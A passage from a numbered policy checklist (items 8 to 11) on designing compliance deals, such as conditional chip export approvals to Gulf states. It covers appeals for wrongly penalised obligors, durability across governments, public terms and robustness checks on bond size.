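8. Could an honest obligor lose the benefit by mistake? It needs a quick way to challenge a finding.
9. Would the next government keep the deal? An obligor that doubts it has less reason to comply now.
10. Can outsiders read the terms? The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested publicising the requirements for the Gulf approvals.
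11. Does the obligor still have a reason to comply if d, w or L is half the grantor's estimate, or C is double? If not, the grantor should ask for a larger bond or hold back more of the benefit before it signs.
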